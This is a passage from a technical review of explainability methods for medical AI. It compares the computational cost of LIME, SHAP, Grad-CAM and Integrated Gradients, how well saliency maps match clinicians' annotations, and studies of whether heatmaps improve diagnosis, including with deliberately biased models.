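The oral cancer studies are a better test of whether computing time kept researchers from using LIME. Of the 127 studies, 27 took their data from a single public collection of 131 photographs. In the faster version of Costa da Silva's pathology test, LIME took 8.3 seconds per image, with 10,000 altered copies of each. Photographs of 224 by 224 pixels have about five times as many pixels as those images, so LIME might take 45 seconds for each. It could then explain all 131 in a little over an hour and a half, and a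 paper usually shows only a few examples. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be why only one study in the whole review used LIME.

Some researchers use saliency methods alongside LIME. Aravindkumar and colleagues found that many papers combined two or more methods, including Grad-CAM with LIME, to check one explanation against another.

### Two studies that name cost

Some researchers working with patient records have recently cited computation as a reason to choose saliency methods. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* presents BERT-LER, a transformer that Sanofi researchers and a colleague built with data from 75 million patients. The model treats a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. Its developers chose Integrated Gradients over SHAP, and over deleting codes one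 at a time, "primarily for scalability", because the number of steps in Integrated Gradients doesn't grow with the length of the record.

But BERT-LER accepts at most 512 codes and drops the earliest ones from longer records. The table shows what this means for a full record, assuming each forward pass takes a millisecond. The last column covers the 10,859 test patients in one of BERT-LER's tasks, predicting severe asthma attacks.

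| Method | Forward passes per patient | One patient | All test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 0.15 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Deleting one code at a time | 513 | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 900 | 0.9 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| KernelSHAP, one reference record | 3,072 | 3.1 seconds | 9.3 hours |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background records | 307,200 | 5 minutes | 39 days |

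Even the slowest of these methods might be tolerable for one patient, but the developers explained every patient in the test set, and they had two other asthma tasks and 14 more on a public benchmark. Their argument against KernelSHAP is therefore sound for their purpose, particularly with a large background set. With a single reference record, such as the all-zero baseline they used for Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP would run overnight for each task.

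Their argument against deleting codes is weaker. Deletion is slower than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps but faster than Integrated Gradients with 300, and a similar method, feature ablation, beat Integrated Gradients in the intensive-care comparison described in the previous section. A better reason to avoid deletion might be that the same illness often appears several times in a long history, so deleting one code may not change the prediction.

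In *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control*, Pham, Mai and colleagues (2025) used records from an Irish hospital to predict deaths, readmissions, lengths of stay and which patients would acquire a type of bacteria that resists powerful antibiotics. They similarly argue that SHAP has to sample from an exponentially large number of feature combinations, whereas Integrated Gradients is efficient and well suited to differentiable networks.

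KernelSHAP's running time depends on how many combinations it samples, though, and it can be short for records like theirs, which were mostly tabular, with features such as the admission ward and the number of earlier admissions. Running time matters more in this study because Pham and colleagues computed attributions for three types of network in each fold of a five-fold cross-validation, which makes 15 trained networks for each outcome. If KernelSHAP took an hour for one network, it would take 15 hours for each outcome.

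They also note that Integrated Gradients is underused for clinical tables, where SHAP and LIME are common. They were therefore departing from the usual practice, partly for efficiency. Of the studies discussed here, theirs comes closest to the common account.

### Other arguments for Integrated Gradients

Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) also chose Integrated Gradients, but they did not give the amount of computation as a reason. In *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure*, they developed a network called TRisk using the records of 403,534 British patients with heart failure. They say that Integrated Gradients gives "a clear measure" of which parts of the input most influenced the model's decision. SHAP's supporters could say the same of SHAP, so this is a reason to explain the network but hardly a reason to choose Integrated Gradients over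 SHAP.

Speed may have mattered anyway, judging by how the researchers used the attributions. They averaged the contribution of each diagnosis, drug and procedure over the validation patients, including 99,382 in Britain, and broke the results down by sex, age and time since the event. Most diseases contributed less to the predicted risk as time passed, but cancers still raised it after more than ten years. This analysis needs many patients, since few will have had a particular cancer at a particular time. TRisk also accepts up to 512 codes, so at a millisecond per pass, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would take about four hours for the British patients, and KernelSHAP with one reference record would take about three and a half days.

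In *BiPETE*, Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025) use Integrated Gradients to explain a network that predicts which patients with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder will develop an alcohol or drug disorder. They justify the method by two of its axioms, completeness and the requirement that a feature gets a nonzero attribution only if it influences the prediction. They conclude that researchers can naturally combine attributions for single patients into results for a whole dataset. Shapley values satisfy versions of both axioms, so these are reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients to plain gradients but not to SHAP.

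Lee and colleagues also lose much of what the axioms provide when they combine the attributions. For each code, they divide its average attribution among patients correctly predicted to develop the disorder by its average among patients correctly predicted not to. They read a ratio above 1 as a sign of higher risk and a ratio below 1 as a sign of lower risk. If a code's average attribution is 0.1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, the code raised the predicted risk in both groups, but its ratio of 0.25 would count as a sign of lower risk. Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is one of the strongest signs of lower risk on their list for depression, with a ratio of 0.0115, but the ratio alone can't show whether naloxone raised or lowered the network's predictions.

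### Neural networks explained with SHAP

Researchers still use KernelSHAP on neural networks. *Explainable machine learning for stroke risk prediction* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on a public dataset of 10,000 people, using features such as age, blood glucose and smoking. It explained the tree models with TreeSHAP and the neural network with KernelSHAP, using 100 randomly chosen training records as the background set.

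Tang and colleagues describe this background set as a balance between accuracy and computational efficiency. Computing time therefore affected how they ran SHAP, but it didn't lead them to another method. If each record has 20 inputs after encoding, the default setting takes 208,800 passes, or about 21 seconds at 10,000 passes a second. Switching to Integrated Gradients would have saved very little time, and the trees would still have needed a different method. With SHAP, they could present all their models in the same kind of chart.

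The COVID-19 study described earlier made a similar compromise. Both studies show that researchers don't always give up SHAP when they use a neural network. But their inputs were small tables, so they don't show that KernelSHAP would be practical for a record with thousands of inputs.

Counting the users of SHAP is also harder for deep networks, because some SHAP algorithms are saliency methods. According to the BERT-LER paper, two earlier transformers for patient records, ExBEHRT and M-BEHRT, were explained with "expected or integrated gradients". Expected gradients is another name for GradientSHAP, so one researcher could report such a study as using SHAP and another as using gradients. A review that counts names may therefore count a researcher who switched from KernelSHAP to GradientSHAP as a SHAP user both before and after, even if they switched to reduce computation.

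### Software, habit and the form of the data

Imaging researchers prefer heatmaps to bar charts because a doctor can compare the highlighted area with the scan. This doesn't explain why they prefer Grad-CAM to LIME, since LIME can also highlight parts of an image. But Grad-CAM is easier to use, because the user doesn't have to decide how to divide the image into patches, how many altered copies to make or how wide the neighbourhood should be. A researcher might prefer it for that reason even if every method ran instantly.

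Software may have had a similar influence on work with patient records. BERT-LER's developers computed their attributions with transformers-interpret, a package for explaining language models that runs on Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch. They had to adapt it slightly, replacing word positions with the dates of medical events, and the labels that tell one sentence from another with the levels of test results. Because they treated a patient's history like a text, they could use existing tools for text. Captum also includes LIME and KernelSHAP, so the library didn't limit them to Integrated Gradients.

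Habit probably has some effect on the choice of method too, though it is harder to measure. By the time BERT-LER appeared, researchers had used gradients to explain several transformers for patient records, and a developer who follows the design of those models can easily copy the explanation method too. Similarly, a researcher who uses boosted trees on tabular data will find SHAP in most papers on similar data.

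The computation SHAP requires seems to be a minor reason for Grad-CAM's popularity in imaging. GradientSHAP is fast and comes with SHAP's own software, so it should have removed much of this obstacle, yet only 3 of the 127 oral cancer studies used any form of SHAP.

Computing time is a more convincing explanation for transformers that process patient records, because developers often want attributions for thousands of patients and two of the studies above cite efficiency as a reason for their choice. It can explain why developers avoided KernelSHAP, but GradientSHAP would also have been fast enough. Their choice of Integrated Gradients over other fast methods probably had more to do with its simple baseline, the available software and the example of earlier studies.

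## Whether saliency maps match clinical findings and help clinicians

Several groups have asked radiologists to outline abnormalities on medical images and measured how well heatmaps match the outlines. Others have tested whether doctors make better diagnoses when they see a heatmap. Most of this work covers saliency methods on images, and little of it compares them with LIME or SHAP.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

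*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP. The only perturbation-based method was occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in the model's output. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts agree.

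The researchers measured how much each saliency map overlapped the outline (IoU) and the hit rate, which is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel fell inside the outline. A map can overlap poorly and still count as a hit. On one X-ray, the IoU was only 0.078, but the brightest pixel was inside the outline.

Grad-CAM generally located findings better than the other six methods, including occlusion. But its average overlap was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29 per cent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76 per cent lower and the hit rate 66 per cent lower. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and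 atelectasis (lung tissue that has partly collapsed).

Some of the gap may come from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Suppose a network relies entirely on a round nodule 1 centimetre wide, and the heatmap marks only the 2.5-centimetre cell that contains it. The nodule covers about 0.8 square centimetres and the cell covers 6.25, so the IoU is about 0.13, even though the heatmap is as accurate as its grid allows.

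Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. They compared these with a simple baseline, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every new patient whatever their X-ray shows. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which treats each pixel as a separate case. Higher values are better.

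| Method | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

(XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them using Integrated Gradients.)

Only XRAI did better than the average outline. On collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM was not significantly different from the average outline, and Integrated Gradients was significantly worse. A radiologist could therefore find a heatmap convincing just because it is bright where the disease usually appears.

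Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate an abnormality use a network trained to do so. This is sensible, but such a network needs outlined images for training, which take radiologists a long time to produce. It also doesn't explain why a different network predicted pneumonia.

They also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of heatmaps, on a scale where 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176, while two networks trained to outline the abnormality scored 0.976. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the saliency methods, because the outlining networks had learned to produce the same outlines, whereas two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image.

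Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing the scrambling test if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient usually did. XRAI failed on both datasets, even though it was the best at locating disease. Guided Backprop passed, although it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' original experiments. These conflicting results are another reason not to rely heavily on the test.

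Some newer studies report a much closer match. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images, and its brightest point was inside the tumour 91 per cent of the time. The few tumours it missed or barely highlighted were mostly very small or faint. By comparison, Grad-CAM's overlap with pathologists' markings in Costa da Silva's lymph node study was 0.38.

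Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray network, and judged that 95 wholly or partly covered the expected abnormality. They saw signs in 9 heatmaps that the network was responding to an artefact. But all 100 heatmaps came from correct predictions, so the review can't show what heatmaps look like when the network is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a warning.

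### When the network is to blame

A heatmap that misses the abnormality may still correctly show what the network relied on, as the heatmaps over the metal markers did. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network trained on X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" could learn to recognise the drain. An accurate heatmap would then highlight the drain and score badly when compared with a radiologist's outline of the lung.

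Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a poor match. For example, the network was excellent at detecting medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the saliency map's brightest pixel was on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. The network may have relied on other signs that a patient was seriously ill, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to pick out a thin tube.

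They also found that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. The network may have been less confident when it relied on the wrong part of the image. But a large, obvious abnormality could also make the network more confident and be easier for Grad-CAM to locate, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to digitally remove the device and check whether the prediction changes, as the researchers did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

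A close match with clinical findings doesn't prove much either. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* warns that a heatmap over a plausible part of a bone X-ray may reflect normal anatomy or an artefact rather than the injury.

### Explanations of deterioration alerts

Hospitals sometimes record what set off an alert, which gives researchers something to check explanations against when the data are vital signs and radiologists can't outline a finding. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used such records from an Australian hospital to compare SHAP with deep Taylor decomposition on the same neural network, which predicted whether a patient would set off an alert for deterioration within eight hours. Deep Taylor decomposition is a saliency method that passes relevance back through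 the layers much as LRP does.

For each correct prediction, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked feature came from the vital sign that later set off the alert. If low oxygen saturation caused the alert, for example, the average or lowest oxygen reading would count as a match. They also tested SHAP on gradient-boosted trees.

| Model and method | Matches | Cases where an administrative feature ranked first | Matches among the other cases |
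|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | about 75% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | about 79% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | about 76% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. The administrative feature was usually the length of the patient's stay, which can never match because it doesn't trigger any alert. Excluding those cases moves SHAP from slightly behind to slightly ahead on the neural network, so these results give little reason to prefer either method.

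They also don't show which method is more faithful. A model may have relied on length of stay, or on a fast breathing rate that correctly predicts a later fall in oxygen saturation. In the second case, an explanation that named the breathing rate would be faithful but would count as a mismatch. A doctor wants to know what is about to go wrong, and the trigger is closer to that.

SHAP was more consistent when the researchers retrained the models, and deep Taylor decomposition was the least consistent. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) found a 47 to 80 per cent match between the explanations and recorded triggers. They concluded that the explanations were not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, but could help developers find faults in a model.

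### Do heatmaps improve diagnosis?

To test whether a heatmap helps doctors, researchers need to compare doctors who see the prediction and the heatmap with doctors who see only the prediction. Otherwise, they may credit the heatmap with a benefit that comes from the prediction.

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade diabetic eye disease in 1,796 photographs of the retina. The ophthalmologists worked without help, with a neural network's predicted grades, or with both the grades and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

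| Help given | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

(Sensitivity here is the share of patients with moderate or worse disease whom the doctor identified, and specificity is the share of the others whom the doctor correctly ruled out.)

Almost all of the improvement in sensitivity came from the grades. Grades with heatmaps made the doctors more accurate on patients with the disease but less accurate on patients without it. One likely reason is that a heatmap highlights something in almost every image, including those of healthy eyes, so the doctor may mistake a harmless spot for a lesion.

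Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presents the study as showing that explanations can raise doctors' accuracy and confidence. This overstates the heatmaps' benefit, since Sayres and colleagues found that in most cases they added nothing to the grades. Both kinds of help also slowed grading, although the doctors sped up with practice. In a busy clinic, the time a doctor spends studying a heatmap could easily matter more than the time a computer takes to produce it.

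A study of brain scans had a similar result. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

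The lung CT study reports a much bigger benefit. Three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent accuracy when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, which on 912 images would mean going from about 30 errors to one. They also read about 25 per cent faster. However, each radiologist read the scans first without the heatmaps and then with them, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same scans again. The radiologists also never saw the network's prediction without a heatmap, so although the study may show that the network helps, it can't show whether Grad-CAM contributed.

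### When the prediction is wrong

Regulators and developers often hope that explanations will help doctors notice a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized study of 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

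Each participant was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The trial's public record, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third predicted COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

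Participants' accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore reduce some of the harm from bias, but they are very unlikely to undo all of it.

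These heatmaps gave participants a fair chance to spot the problem. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that they clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heatmap only shows bright areas over the bones, and the doctor still has to work out that the network is using the bones to estimate age and treating age as a sign of pneumonia. Ghassemi and colleagues similarly object that doctors have to guess what a highlighted area means. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, so many also had no reason to be suspicious. Training might therefore make heatmaps more useful, though the trial didn't test this.

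A heatmap in the right place can make a wrong prediction more convincing, so even a method that matched radiologists' outlines perfectly would not necessarily make diagnosis safer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared textual and visual explanations of medical images, found that explanations helped when both they and the AI's advice were correct. Inaccurate explanations of correct advice made people perform worse, while correct explanations of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. Suppose a network classifies a harmless nodule as cancer and the heatmap covers the nodule exactly. The heatmap would score well against a radiologist's outline, but it might persuade the doctor to order an unnecessary biopsy.

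The trial used written cases, so participants couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague. Half of the AI-assisted cases used biased models, presumably a far larger share than in a working hospital. Evidence from real clinics is scarce. Ud Din and colleagues found one study that used AI with Grad-CAM live in an emergency department, with 45 physicians. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

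### Are LIME and SHAP any better for clinicians?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 of them, SHAP in 9, and LIME and Integrated Gradients in 6 each. The median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias.

Of the 34 studies that directly measured clinicians' decisions, the review classifies 23 as positive. This overstates the benefit of explanations, because the review's examples of positive results include the neurosurgeon study, where the improvement came almost entirely from the prediction. Of the six studies that directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, only two found a benefit, while two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In both studies that found a benefit, the explanations were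 designed specifically to stop doctors from accepting advice too easily.

Comparisons of LIME or SHAP with saliency methods mostly measure people's preferences. In the largest study in the review, 118 participants saw explanations from LIME, LRP or a method that shows how the image would have to change for the prediction to change. Participants understood and trusted the altered images more than the LIME or LRP explanations. They were not medical experts, so the result may not hold for radiologists. *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025) describes a user study by Ihongbe and colleagues in which participants generally found Grad-CAM more intuitive and reliable than LIME.

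Clinicians often like SHAP too. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular staff, many of whom supported SHAP charts and said the explanations fitted their experience. One was pleased that the chart put NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, at the top, as they would have guessed. Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A chart that fits clinicians' experience is plausible, but that fit can't show whether the chart is faithful to the model or leads to better treatment.

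Clinicians can also prefer an explanation method and still trust the AI too much. In one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58 per cent of cases, but they also followed the AI in 86 per cent of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Sayres and colleagues tested LIME or SHAP, so their results can't show whether a hospital would gain anything by paying for the extra computation. A direct test would give clinicians the same predictions from the same network, some wrong, and randomly assign each clinician to see no explanation, SHAP values or a saliency method's attributions. Tabular patient data would suit this test well because SHAP and Integrated Gradients values can be shown in the same kind of bar chart, so any difference between their effects would come from the values rather than the chart's design.

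Such a trial would need about 5,700 clinicians across the two groups in each comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, assuming it were as precise for its size as Jabbour and colleagues' comparison of biased models with and without heatmaps. It would need fewer clinicians if each one read more cases.
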